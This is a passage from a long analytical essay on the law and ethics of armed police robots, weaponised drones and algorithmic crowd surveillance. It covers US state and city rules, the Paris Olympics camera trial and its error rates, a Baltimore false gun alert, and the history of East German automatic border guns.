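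The human rights rule of necessity is harder to satisfy, because the threat has to be immediate. Johnson would probably have shot anyone who came near him, but the police controlled whether anyone did. If they could have held the corridor and waited, part of the danger came from their own decision to end the siege. Their best defense is that Johnson claimed to have planted bombs. Officers could not know that the claim was false, and confining him to a corridor would not have protected people from any bombs elsewhere in the city.

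In early 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers over their use of a bomb robot. Grand juries meet in secret, decide only whether the evidence justifies a criminal trial, and give no reasons, so the decision offered other police forces no guidance on using such robots.

### San Francisco changes its mind

San Francisco tried to write rules for police robots in 2022. A new California law required police forces to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval to use it, and the San Francisco police listed robots. The first draft of the policy did not mention deadly force. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence saying that robots "shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person". According to *San Francisco police department robots deadly force* (2022), the police crossed it out. Their replacement allowed robots as a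 deadly force option when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed the other options. Peskin accepted the change, reasoning that lethal force might be the only choice in some situations.

On 29 November San Francisco's supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. According to Har and Lauer, it allowed robots armed with explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The draft let police bring out the robots in "critical" or "exigent" circumstances. Before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned that a force that read those words broadly could take an armed robot to a protest, even if the robot could fire only when a death was imminent (EFF 2022). Across the bay, Oakland police had proposed a similar policy in October and dropped it within a week.

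San Francisco's permission lasted about as long. After a public outcry, the supervisors voted on 6 December to bar deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to committee. The city was the first to ban the practice, but EFF now argues that other cities should go further and ban less-lethal force by robots and drones. San Francisco's ban covers only deadly force, so it does not apply to robots that fire pepper balls or spray irritant, the weapons police would use on a crowd.

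### What the states forbid

North Dakota made the same distinction earlier. In 2015 a Republican legislator, Rick Becker, sponsored a bill mainly to make police get a warrant before using drones for surveillance. It also banned all weapons on police drones. The state's Peace Officers Association dropped its opposition in return for amendments it had proposed, one of which changed "all weapons" to "lethal weapons". The association's president, quoted in a newspaper article attached to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2017 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2017), explained that special weapons teams wanted to be able to deliver nonlethal munitions, such as pepper spray, to a barricaded suspect.

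North Dakota's drone law did not prohibit police from arming drones with Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets, and 43 other states had not prohibited this either. NPR's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015) and many other reports presented the statute as the first to permit armed police drones, though it permitted nothing new. The sheriff of Grand Forks County, whose department was then the only one in the state with clearance to fly drones, said his officers would not even think of arming one.

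Becker did not want to rely on department policies, which can change, so he returned in 2017 with a bill to ban the remaining weapons. By then, North Dakota police had spent months confronting protesters against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Becker argued that force at such protests should come from officers on the ground, "because that is the human component". A committee member asked who decides whether a weapon is lethal, and the minutes record no clear answer. The chairman thought the bill singled out the police, who in his view did a good job. The committee voted nine to four to recommend rejecting it.

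Other states had already gone further. The article in the committee's papers counted six whose bans made no distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons: Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin. *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* adds Vermont and, from 2017, Florida. Illinois joined them in June 2023 with a law more relevant to protests than most. According to *Illinois now lets cops fly drones over events* (2023), it allowed police for the first time to fly drones over public events but forbade them to attach weapons. The wording of these bans varies, but all of them concern drones, so they do not cover wheeled robots or launchers mounted on posts.

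California nearly banned armed robots of every kind. Assembly Bill 2681 would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon, and Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) notes that it deliberately made no exception for the police. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by Putman in *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*, he supported restrictions in general but gave the example of a barricaded armed suspect, whom police sometimes drive into the open with less-lethal force from a remotely operated robot.

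That is a good example, and Dallas strengthens it, since a robot carrying gas might have ended that siege without a death. But the example involves one armed person in a building that police have surrounded. It gives no reason to allow the same robot near a demonstration, and a narrower exception would have met the objection. The follow-up bill instead exempts any government official acting within the scope of their job. According to CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025), the Senate has not moved the bill since March 2025.

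A New York law in force since 25 August 2026 makes it a crime to fly a drone rigged to drop, spray or fire something in a dangerous way. This law, too, exempts government employees acting within their duties, according to the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's guidance for officers, *Unlawful Use of a Drone and Law Enforcement Drone Mitigation Authority* (2026). A separate bill would forbid the state's police to use weaponised robots, or unarmed ones that might injure people. It has been in a Senate committee since January 2026, according to Legilist's *S 3049* (2025).

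### The federal rule on armed drones

In every state, Section 363 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the FAA authorises it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The definition of "dangerous weapon" comes from a criminal statute on weapons in federal buildings and covers any device or substance that is used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury.

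The federal rule on armed drones plainly covers a drone with a gun or a grenade. Less-lethal weapons are harder to classify. Federal criminal law elsewhere counts the lasting loss of an organ's function as serious bodily injury, and pepper balls have blinded people at American protests, so a drone that fires them is probably armed with a dangerous weapon. The case for tear gas in the open air is weaker, although a metal canister falling on someone's head might qualify. The FAA can also authorize armed drones, which makes the rule a permit requirement. It was written to protect aviation and people below, and it does not require police to show that their use of force is necessary or proportionate.

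It also stops where the airspace does. The FAA does not regulate flight inside buildings, and a ground robot is not an aircraft.

### The Massachusetts bill

The broadest American proposal still alive in 2026 is House bill 5444 in Massachusetts. Its supporters talked mostly about threats from civilians. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, when presenting the bill on the floor, Michael Day cited a Tennessee man who had prepared a drone bomb for an electricity substation and an Arizona teenager who had planned to attack a Pride parade. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) records that Boston Dynamics, which builds a well-known robot dog, also testified for the Senate version in 2025, and that it and several competitors had pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their products.

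*An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), a Massachusetts House bill, defines a robotic device as one capable of "locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands, responds to sensor data or both. The bill is unusual in covering machines that react to their own sensors. It defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury, and its listed examples include chemical irritants and kinetic impact projectiles, a category that covers rubber bullets. Anyone who knowingly makes, sells, possesses or operates a robotic device carrying such a weapon would serve at least 18 months.

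Press summaries have made the police exceptions sound wider than they are. The Gazette wrote that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal "or imminent threats", and Mintz described the exceptions in similar terms. The bill lets police use an armed robot to destroy or defuse explosives. It also lets them use one to destroy property if somebody is about to be killed or badly hurt, which would cover blowing in a door during a siege. Nothing in it lets them use one against a person. Officers who did in Boston what the Dallas police did in 2016 would be committing a felony, unless a court accepted some general defence of necessity. Newsom's robot with tear gas for a barricaded gunman would be illegal too. (A third exception covers testing and training, but it refers to the wrong clauses, and read literally it leaves out training for bomb disposal.)

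The ban on armed devices applies to "any person", which appears to include the police, because the bill would not need to exempt police bomb squads from a ban that did not bind them. Police lawyers could make a weak argument that the ban leaves the police out because it lacks a phrase used in the next subsection. That subsection, on threats, harassment and restraint, applies to any person "whether or not acting under color of law", meaning with official authority.

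The rule on restraint is the most original part of the bill. It forbids anyone, including officials, from using a robotic device to physically restrain a person or attempt to do so, and the police exceptions do not cover it. A drone that fires a net over a fleeing protester would break this rule even if a court decided that a net was not a weapon. A robot dog that pinned someone to the ground would probably break it too. The bill does not define "restrain", so it is less clear whether a row of robots blocking a street restrains the people behind it.

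The warrant clause would do much less at a protest. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robotic device onto private property, or to use one for surveillance, only where an officer would need a warrant to do the same, and officers don't need a warrant to stand in a public square. The clause also covers only devices carrying a weapon or "disrupter technology", so it would not apply to an ordinary camera drone, despite the Gazette's summary.

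Protesters would gain more from the right to sue. Anyone harmed by a violation could seek damages, an injunction and legal fees. A person gassed by a police drone in Massachusetts would have to prove only that the drone was carrying an irritant and that the gas had harmed them, whereas the Phoenix protesters in *Puente* had to prove a seizure. Police would also have to file quarterly public reports of every use of an armed robotic device.

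The bill has two large gaps that matter for crowds. First, it exempts the Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard, which governors call out when the police cannot control disorder. Second, although it does not exempt the immigration agents whose conduct at protests led to the lawsuits in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, the U.S. Constitution generally prevents a state from prosecuting federal officers for acts that were reasonably necessary to their duties.

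The House passed the bill on 20 May 2026 by 155 votes to 1, and the Senate sent it to its Ways and Means committee the next day. The formal session ended on 31 July without a Senate vote, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in that committee at the end of August. The Senate could still pass it in an informal session, where a single objection can usually block a bill. Otherwise the bill lapses when a new legislature meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again, as they have in every session since 2017.

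### The companies and the schools

Commercial interest in arming police drones also goes back to Dallas. A few months after the killing, staff of Taser International, which makes the stun gun, met police customers at a chiefs' conference in San Diego. According to *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (Enemark, 2021), the company said the Dallas robot had prompted questions about mounting a Taser on an unmanned vehicle. The chiefs' association held, and still held when Enemark wrote, that police drones should carry no weapons, because arming them might turn the public against unarmed drones as well. Enemark points out that this objection disappears if public opinion shifts.

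In June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon (formerly Taser International) announced that it was developing a Taser drone to stop such attacks. Its ethics board had already advised against a limited trial with police. Nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that the board feared the drones would stun innocent students or be hacked.

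Four years later a smaller company, Campus Guardian Angel of Austin, Texas, has got further with the same idea. The company, which had also taken the name Mithril Defense by July 2026, keeps drones in boxes in school hallways. A teacher raises the alarm with a panic button or an app, and pilots in Austin fly the drones at the attacker. The drones can flash strobes, fire pepper balls, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles an hour. The company aims to reach a gunman within 15 seconds. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, argues that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, before police normally arrive.

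Florida's legislature paid $557,000 for a trial in three schools of drones meant to stop shootings, and the state has since approved another $564,000. Deltona High School was the first, with a plan for 39 drones. Georgia set aside $550,000 for five schools, but The Current (2026) reported in May that one had declined and the others were still deciding. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own drones. The U.S. House Appropriations Committee has said that schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on American-made nonlethal drones. Blad (2026) notes in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting, and that they cannot get through a closed door unless a person opens it.

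Critics worry most about mistakes. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told the Inquirer that a remote pilot with a split second to decide might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the gunman. EFF adds that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit the people running away behind it. A school shooting is one of the few cases in which almost any less-lethal force would be proportionate, so these critics question identification and effectiveness rather than the right to use force. The software does not choose the target here either.

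The school drones are relevant to protests because permission to use force for one purpose can expand to others. Marston said the drones would not break up a playground fight but could act if a student drew a knife. That extension is defensible, but it is broader than what legislators were told when they voted for a system to stop shootings. Florida also shows that a general ban can leave much unsettled. The state outlawed armed police drones in 2017 and is now paying for drones with pepper gel, and it is not obvious how this fits with the ban.

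In April 2026, U.S. Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced a bill for an FAA trial of police drones with nonlethal weapons. The bill, Bill Sponsor's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), reaffirms the 2018 ban but makes an exception for the trial. The FAA would run the trial, report to Congress, and begin writing a permanent approval process within 60 days of the report. The drones could carry "targeting sensors", so the bill would allow computer aiming.

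The bill would let police use the drones only in an active shooter event, meaning that someone is trying to kill people with guns or explosives and will go on threatening lives unless police use force at once. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) says the bill also covers hostage situations, but the definition includes them only if the hostage-taker is trying to kill people that way. A protest, however violent, would not qualify unless someone in it was doing the same. The bill would not cover the Austin pilots, because it would apply only to drones that law enforcement operates.

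Skydio, one of the largest suppliers of drones to American police, has changed its position on armed drones. In 2020 it published a promise not to put weapons on its drones and to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had got some of this wrong. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that he confirmed US Army experiments with grenade droppers on Skydio drones and called company policies against such uses "dangerously misguided". He argues that these policies stop only responsible customers, because others ignore the manufacturer's terms.

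Bry was talking about the military, whose commanders answer to elected leaders, and he did not propose arming the police. He did not take back the promise on fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it never covered tear gas. Still, New York police already fly Skydio drones over demonstrations. DroneXL's editor watched them hover above the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration, landing only for new batteries. EFF concludes that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on law. That is too sweeping for Illinois but about right for states without a ban, where one company can remove the main obstacle by changing its policy.

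### Does distance make force too easy?

Supporters of armed robots first point to the danger officers face. Justice says the drones would protect police "without ever needing to use deadly force". Enemark, a specialist in the ethics of drones, argues that distance may also protect the suspect. An officer who is out of danger has less reason to be afraid, and frightened officers sometimes shoot people who pose no threat. Sending a machine can also give officers time to talk, wait or take a second look.

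Against this he sets what the officer loses. A pilot sees through a camera, may misjudge what is happening, and cannot easily win the cooperation of people who are looking up at a machine. (He also wrote that no police force anywhere had yet used an armed drone violently, overlooking the gas drones at the Gaza fence three years earlier.)

When North Dakota passed its law, the ACLU (2015), a civil liberties organisation, argued mainly that force becomes too easy when the person using it is far away. It cited the Taser, which manufacturers first sold as an alternative to the gun. Officers came to use it routinely to make stubborn people obey, in situations where nobody would have drawn a gun. The ACLU expected armed drones to be overused in the same way, and imagined them flying over protests like those in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014.

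The little evidence from robots themselves points the other way. Har and Lauer found experts agreed that police seldom use robots for force, and Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, said that police departments often do not want the deadlier equipment that companies offer them. But restraint with bombs is poor evidence of restraint with gas. A killing brings a grand jury, lawyers and national news whether the officer was ten feet away or in another building. Releasing irritant over a crowd usually brings none of these, so the officer's own exposure is one of the few deterrents, and distance removes it. Residents of al-Aroub described roughly this result, with a turret firing gas almost nightly.

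The argument about fear is also strongest when one armed suspect threatens officers. It is weaker at a demonstration, where the alternative to sending a machine is often to send nobody and wait. If the officers are already safe behind a screen, they need to identify someone else whom the gas would protect.

The ACLU's worry applies even more strongly to an autonomous system. The operator of a remote launcher still has to decide on each shot and can hesitate, but a single decision to switch on an autonomous launcher covers every shot that follows. Later shots take no further effort or nerve, and nobody has to look at the people they hit.

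### An autonomous gas system at a protest

Two examples show how the rules would treat autonomous systems that police might want to use at a march. One is a drone that finds people throwing things and drops tear gas on them. The other is the launcher on a mast in the city square, loaded with the same gas.

| Rule | Status | Binds police? | Gas drone | Launcher on a mast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | Law | Yes | Not barred | Not covered |
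| Illinois, 2023 | Law | Yes | Barred | Not covered |
| Federal section 363 | Law | Yes, unless the FAA authorises the flight | Unclear | Not covered |
| San Francisco, 2022 | City policy | Yes | Not barred | Not barred |
| New York, 2026 | Law | No | Not barred | Not covered |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed | Yes | Would have barred it | Unclear |
| Massachusetts H 5444 | Pending | Yes, with exceptions | Would bar it | Would probably bar it |

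The drone is illegal for police in Illinois, and in most of the other states with flat bans, because it carries a weapon and flies. It would be equally illegal with a human pilot. This is a strength of the flat bans, because nobody has to argue about whether an officer tapping "approve" forty times a minute has meaningful human control.

Nearly all of these rules leave out the fixed launcher, although it would use the same gas and software on the same people as a mobile robot. Only the Massachusetts bill has a definition that might cover it. A launcher that swivels to follow someone is arguably "capable of movement", but a court could read that phrase to mean a machine that travels. The launchers in Hebron and al-Aroub are fixed, so such equipment already exists. A legislature could remove the doubt by naming fixed devices.

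Guariglia writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (EFF, 30 November 2026) that many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This overlooks the state bans on armed drones, but it is close to true for launchers and ground robots. Where no statute applies, a protester has only the Constitution, which since *Puente* has offered little protection against gas in the western states.

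The strongest practical objection to a flat ban is still Newsom's example of the barricaded gunman. A ban like the Massachusetts one could meet it by making exceptions only for an active shooter event, as defined in Justice's bill to allow armed drones, and for an armed person under siege, defined in a similar clause. Police could then send a machine carrying gas into a building where someone was killing people, but could not fly one over a march just because some marchers were throwing bottles.

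## The Paris Olympics cameras and whether software can judge a crowd

An exception for active shooters works only if someone can identify the shooter. Every other test of force also depends on facts about people, such as who threw a stone and whether they are about to throw another. France has tried software meant to detect such facts in crowds, under a law that required an official evaluation, which recorded its successes and failures. The software controlled no weapons and only sent alerts to people watching screens, who decided whether to send anyone.

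### What the cameras could look for

Article 10 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023), passed ahead of the Paris Games, allowed police and transport operators to run algorithms on live images from security cameras. They could do so only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The article did not cover political demonstrations. Some Paris police staff regretted this and suggested that the software could help when a march suddenly changed direction.

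A decree named eight events that the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the normal direction, entry into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, excessive crowd density and fires. Fights were not among them, so the trial produced no results on violence between people. Staff at both transport operators said they would like to add fight detection.

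The law banned facial recognition, any other use of biometric data, and links to other databases of personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, and people had to keep control of the software at all times. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, relied on these limits when it upheld the article in May 2023. The government then narrowed the trial further by giving up analysis of drone footage, because the technology was not ready, and by buying software that stopped learning once installed.

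An alert gave only the camera, the time and the type of event. It did not mark the person or object responsible on the image, so the operator had to study the scene to work out what had triggered it. SNCF, the national railway, preferred this because its staff would judge for themselves. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked a marker. A launcher that proposed targets would have to mark the person, and its operator would start from the software's choice.

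### What the evaluation found

The official evaluation is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025). The committee had an independent chair and included members of parliament and data protection experts, but also the police and transport operators whose trial it was judging. Those operators supplied the figures, and each counted in its own way. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, with about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP all used a product from the French company Wintics, while the city of Cannes tested one from Videtics.

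| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Entry into a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Entry into a closed area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
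| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software did best on simple geometry. Committee members visiting an Olympic site found that a single step in the wrong direction could trigger a wrong-way alert. The software did worst when different things looked alike, flagging headlights, shop signs and sunlight on fountains as fires. The Paris police dropped the detector for fallen people before putting it into real use because it reacted to any object about the size of a person. In Cannes, it once classified the pavement as a person on the ground.

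The good scores for crowds overstate the software's ability, because operators set high thresholds to keep false alarms down. Some required more than ten people at over five per square metre before the software reported a dense crowd. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that it got no alerts during the Olympics. SNCF got two alerts over the whole trial, and one of its examples of a false surge was a group of people calmly walking the same way. The Comité d'évaluation judged the results uncertain for surges, which are the events that matter most to anyone policing a crowd.

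At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras with a low alarm threshold produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about two a minute around the clock, with one municipal police officer on each shift. Officers dealt with about two thirds of them, and none required anybody to go and look. The city later raised the threshold, chose cameras mounted lower and spent longer on the settings, and its officers became much happier with the system.

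### Why the software failed

Some of the errors had physical causes. A camera flattens depth, so a passenger standing on a platform may appear to have their head and shoulders over the track. Staff had adjusted the settings in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, the software reported puddles as abandoned bags. It made the same error with benches and signs that stations had added for the Games. Detection was worse at night and with cameras mounted high up. Results in the field also differed from the laboratory tests the government had used to choose suppliers.

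A more serious error was that the software sometimes flagged people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. A machine that responded to such alerts with force would harm homeless people more than others. The rule against discriminatory effects covers that harm even if no designer intended it.

Even with perfect detection, a second problem would remain, because a correct alert may not give anybody a reason to act. This matters much more if the action is force. The committee distinguished technical errors from alerts that were correct but useless. Of the 102 abandoned objects that SNCF's software correctly detected during the Olympics, 81 were items such as buckets and cleaning machines. RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts over the same period and thought only 14 worth passing to its security control room, partly because police and volunteers were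 already widely present.

The committee called the software's practical value limited but real. One police operator told the committee that it was "perhaps the future, not the present". RATP halved its response time after an alert. The Paris police credited the software with one intervention, at the rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a riverbank that had no permanent patrol.

The trial tested products chosen in 2023, which could not improve with use. The committee expected a newer generation, built on language and vision models, to perform very well but be harder to regulate, and that generation may have arrived since. The trial's failures with fires and puddles are therefore weak evidence about what software can do in late 2026. A better model would recognise a mop bucket, but somebody would still have to decide what conduct justifies force.

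### How the trial outlived the Games

Members of parliament who reviewed Olympic security concluded that the cameras had not contributed significantly to its success, according to *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026). The law committee of the Sénat, France's upper house, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, and leaned towards more testing. That is reasonable when data are thin, but the trial could continue indefinitely if weak results always justify extending it.

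The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through an amendment to a transport security bill. On 24 April, the Constitutional Council struck out the amendment because it had no link to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. The ruling was procedural and did not assess the merits of the cameras. Parliament later renewed the trial until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics as justification.

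A public order law known as RIPOST expanded the trial in the summer of 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and no longer limits it to particular events. Police may now use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The Constitutional Council upheld almost the whole law. The group opposes the cameras and expects near-permanent use, which the law permits but does not require. In September 2026, the ministerial list of eligible buildings and the fate of the evaluation committee were still unknown.

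This brings the cameras closer to protests. A demonstration still cannot justify switching them on, but people who gather outside a listed building could be in view of cameras that are already running. *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, October 2026) reported that French police were also testing AI meant to anticipate riots. Predictions are harder to check than detections. If police send extra patrols to a district after a warning and no riot follows, they can credit the warning or the patrols, and nobody can show that the warning was false.

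### A false alarm that ended in handcuffs

After football practice on 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He put the empty packet in his pocket. He told Griffin (2025), in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, that minutes later police officers pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car, searched him and found the packet.

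The school's cameras ran gun-detection software from the company Omnilert. Most reports said the software had mistaken the packet for a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education found instead that the movement of Allen's hand had set off the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector found no bias in the system but called for more training. The gun detector in Cannes had also reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses.

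The machine's error did not lead directly to force. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **7:04 p.m.** The software issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer looked at it and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours.
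- **7:23 p.m.** The first patrol arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The human reviewers therefore caught the mistake within two minutes, but the cancellation did not reach the people who acted on the alert. Stevens reports that the school system promised to retrain its staff. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the use of the software. The reviewers' correction partly supports her, but human review gives little protection if a dismissed alert can keep circulating.

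The software's guess reached the officers as a school principal's report that somebody had a weapon, so a court applying *Graham v. Connor* might well excuse them for drawing their guns. A test limited to the officers' conduct would miss the software's mistake, and an injured person would have to bring the claim against whoever designed the chain of messages. The human rights duty of precaution covers planning, so it applies more easily to that design.

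A similar alert at the 2024 Christmas market in Cannes ended quietly. The software reported a weapon near the funfair, and the municipal police officers who went to check found a blunt sword that somebody had won at a stall.

### Twenty violent people in a crowd of ten thousand

The French trial left out fights, so evidence on how well software detects violence comes mainly from academic tests on short video clips. In 2012 Hassner, Itcher and Kliper-Gross published a set of 246 crowd videos. RWF-2000, which Cheng, Cai and Li released in 2019, contains 2,000 five-second surveillance clips, and later models have passed 90 per cent accuracy on it. Scores tend to fall when a model is tested on a collection it was not trained on, much as the French software did less well in stations than in the laboratory.

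Half the clips in each collection show violence, which makes the accuracy figures misleading for monitoring a real street. Suppose a model classifies 95 per cent of clips correctly and errs at the same rate on violent and peaceful ones. An hour of video from one camera contains 720 five-second clips. If nothing violent happens in that hour, the model will raise about 36 false alarms.

The same effect appeared in the calculation about attack leaders at the Gaza fence. If 20 people in a crowd of 10,000 are violent, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 19 violent people and about 100 peaceful ones. Only 16 per cent of those flags are right. If the false-alarm rate drops to 0.1 per cent, the detector flags about 29 people, and 66 per cent of the flags are right. For 19 out of 20 flags to be right, it could wrongly flag just one of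 the 9,980 peaceful people, a false-alarm rate of about one in ten thousand.

The French figures cannot be compared directly with these rates. They give the share of alerts that were false, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of peaceful people, or ordinary bags, that the software flagged. Nobody counted how many ordinary bags went past the cameras, so that rate cannot be calculated for the French system.

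False alarms accumulate because a camera looks at the same people repeatedly. Suppose the better detector, with its 0.1 per cent rate, makes a fresh judgment on everyone once a minute for an hour, and that its errors are independent. It would then flag about 580 peaceful people at least once. Real errors are not independent, because a man with a drum will trigger the same mistake every minute, so the true number would be lower. But the people wrongly flagged would be flagged repeatedly, which could look like confirmation.

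A human check helps less than one might hope. Suppose an operator reviews the 119 flags from the first detector, correctly dismissing nine in ten of the false ones and wrongly dismissing one in ten of the true ones. About 17 violent and 10 peaceful people remain flagged, so even with an operator this accurate, more than a third of those still flagged are peaceful.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many people in the crowd are violent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people were violent, the first detector would flag 1,900 of them and 80 others, so 96 per cent of its flags would be correct. Such software is therefore most reliable in a general riot and least reliable in a mostly peaceful crowd with a few violent people, where the duty to assess individuals protects the most people.

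### What a correct detection leaves out

So far, a flag has counted as correct if the person was violent, but the law also requires looking at why the person acted. Software watching the city square might correctly report that a woman has struck a man, when she hit him because he was dragging her friend by the hair. A steward pulling two fighters apart makes similar movements to the fighters, and someone throwing a smoking gas canister away from a child makes the same motion as an attacker throwing an object. All of these people would count as correct detections, as the cleaning machines did in the stations.

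The French software also flagged people who were allowed to be there. At Vaires-sur-Marne it reported two police patrols as intruders, and in Cannes it flagged the rifles of soldiers guarding the Christmas market. An operator could dismiss these alerts at once because of the uniforms. At a protest, the innocent explanation for an alert is often something that happened half a minute earlier or off camera.

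Software could take more context into account. A system that keeps the previous few minutes of video might well detect who struck first, and the newest models can describe a scene instead of matching a shape. This would reduce wrong flags, perhaps by a lot. It would help less in judging whether force is necessary, because that depends on what happens next. Someone who has just thrown a bottle may be reaching for another or trying to leave, and tracking them, as the launchers at al-Aroub do, shows only where they are.

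The numbers do not cover bystanders. Even when a detector correctly identifies a bottle-thrower, an area weapon such as gas also affects the people around him. Police would need a separate estimate of how many people the gas would reach, how they could get out and which of them could not run.

### Officers make mistakes too

None of this shows that machines are worse than officers. In the Davis breezeway, officers fired at students who threatened nobody, and no software was involved. The base-rate arithmetic also applies to people. An officer who judged 10,000 strangers from a rooftop and was wrong about 1 per cent of them would make the same 100 false accusations.

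The French trial could have compared the software's performance with that of staff. To count the events the software misses, staff have to watch the same footage, or a sample of it, which would also show what the staff miss. The Comité d'évaluation asked for this several times, but the operators did it only occasionally. SNCF went back through its incident reports and found none that matched the cameras and settings in use. The Paris police made no such check until the committee asked about the patrols at Vaires-sur-Marne. The software had flagged both patrols that entered the area that day, but two cases are weak evidence of how reliably it detects them.

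The committee's other observations suggest that software helps most where nobody is watching. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so without software most feeds would go unwatched. The software was useful on the empty riverbank for the same reason. It added very little at stadium gates where police already stood, and the committee found one camera trained on a side entrance that officers were guarding.

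At a protest, as at the stadium gate, officers are usually already there in numbers, and they can walk up to somebody and ask what is going on, which no camera in the trial could do. Software might still direct them to a corner they cannot see, and an alert that sends an officer to look does little harm when it is wrong. If the same alert releases gas, every false one can hurt people who have done nothing, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a crowd of ten thousand would produce about a hundred false alerts.

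## Automatic guns at the inner German border and the law on spring guns

Courts have already ruled on weapons that fired at people without anyone deciding to shoot. A wire triggered them, so the owner could know only that something would pull it. Some cases concern the fence between East and West Germany, and others concern private owners guarding a garden, a farmhouse and a garage. None involved a crowd, but the judges had to explain what was wrong with a weapon that fires by itself, and some of their reasons also apply to software.

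### The SM-70

About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall and fortified the rest of the border with fences, guards and landmines. It later replaced many of the landmines with the SM-70, a fragmentation mine that hung on the fence. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* described a boxlike device that sprayed shrapnel pellets when someone disturbed a trip wire.

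The SM-70 was a very crude autonomous system. Border troops chose the stretch of fence and armed the device. After that, anyone who disturbed the wire set it off, whether or not a guard was nearby.

Counts of the devices differ. *5 October*, an entry in Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Wall, gives about 60,000. BAOR Locations' *Inner German Border* gives about 37,200 for 1983, along 385 of the border's 1,393 kilometres, or nearly a hundred per kilometre. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of secret police records, a single state factory near Dessau made them, and none stood at the Berlin Wall.

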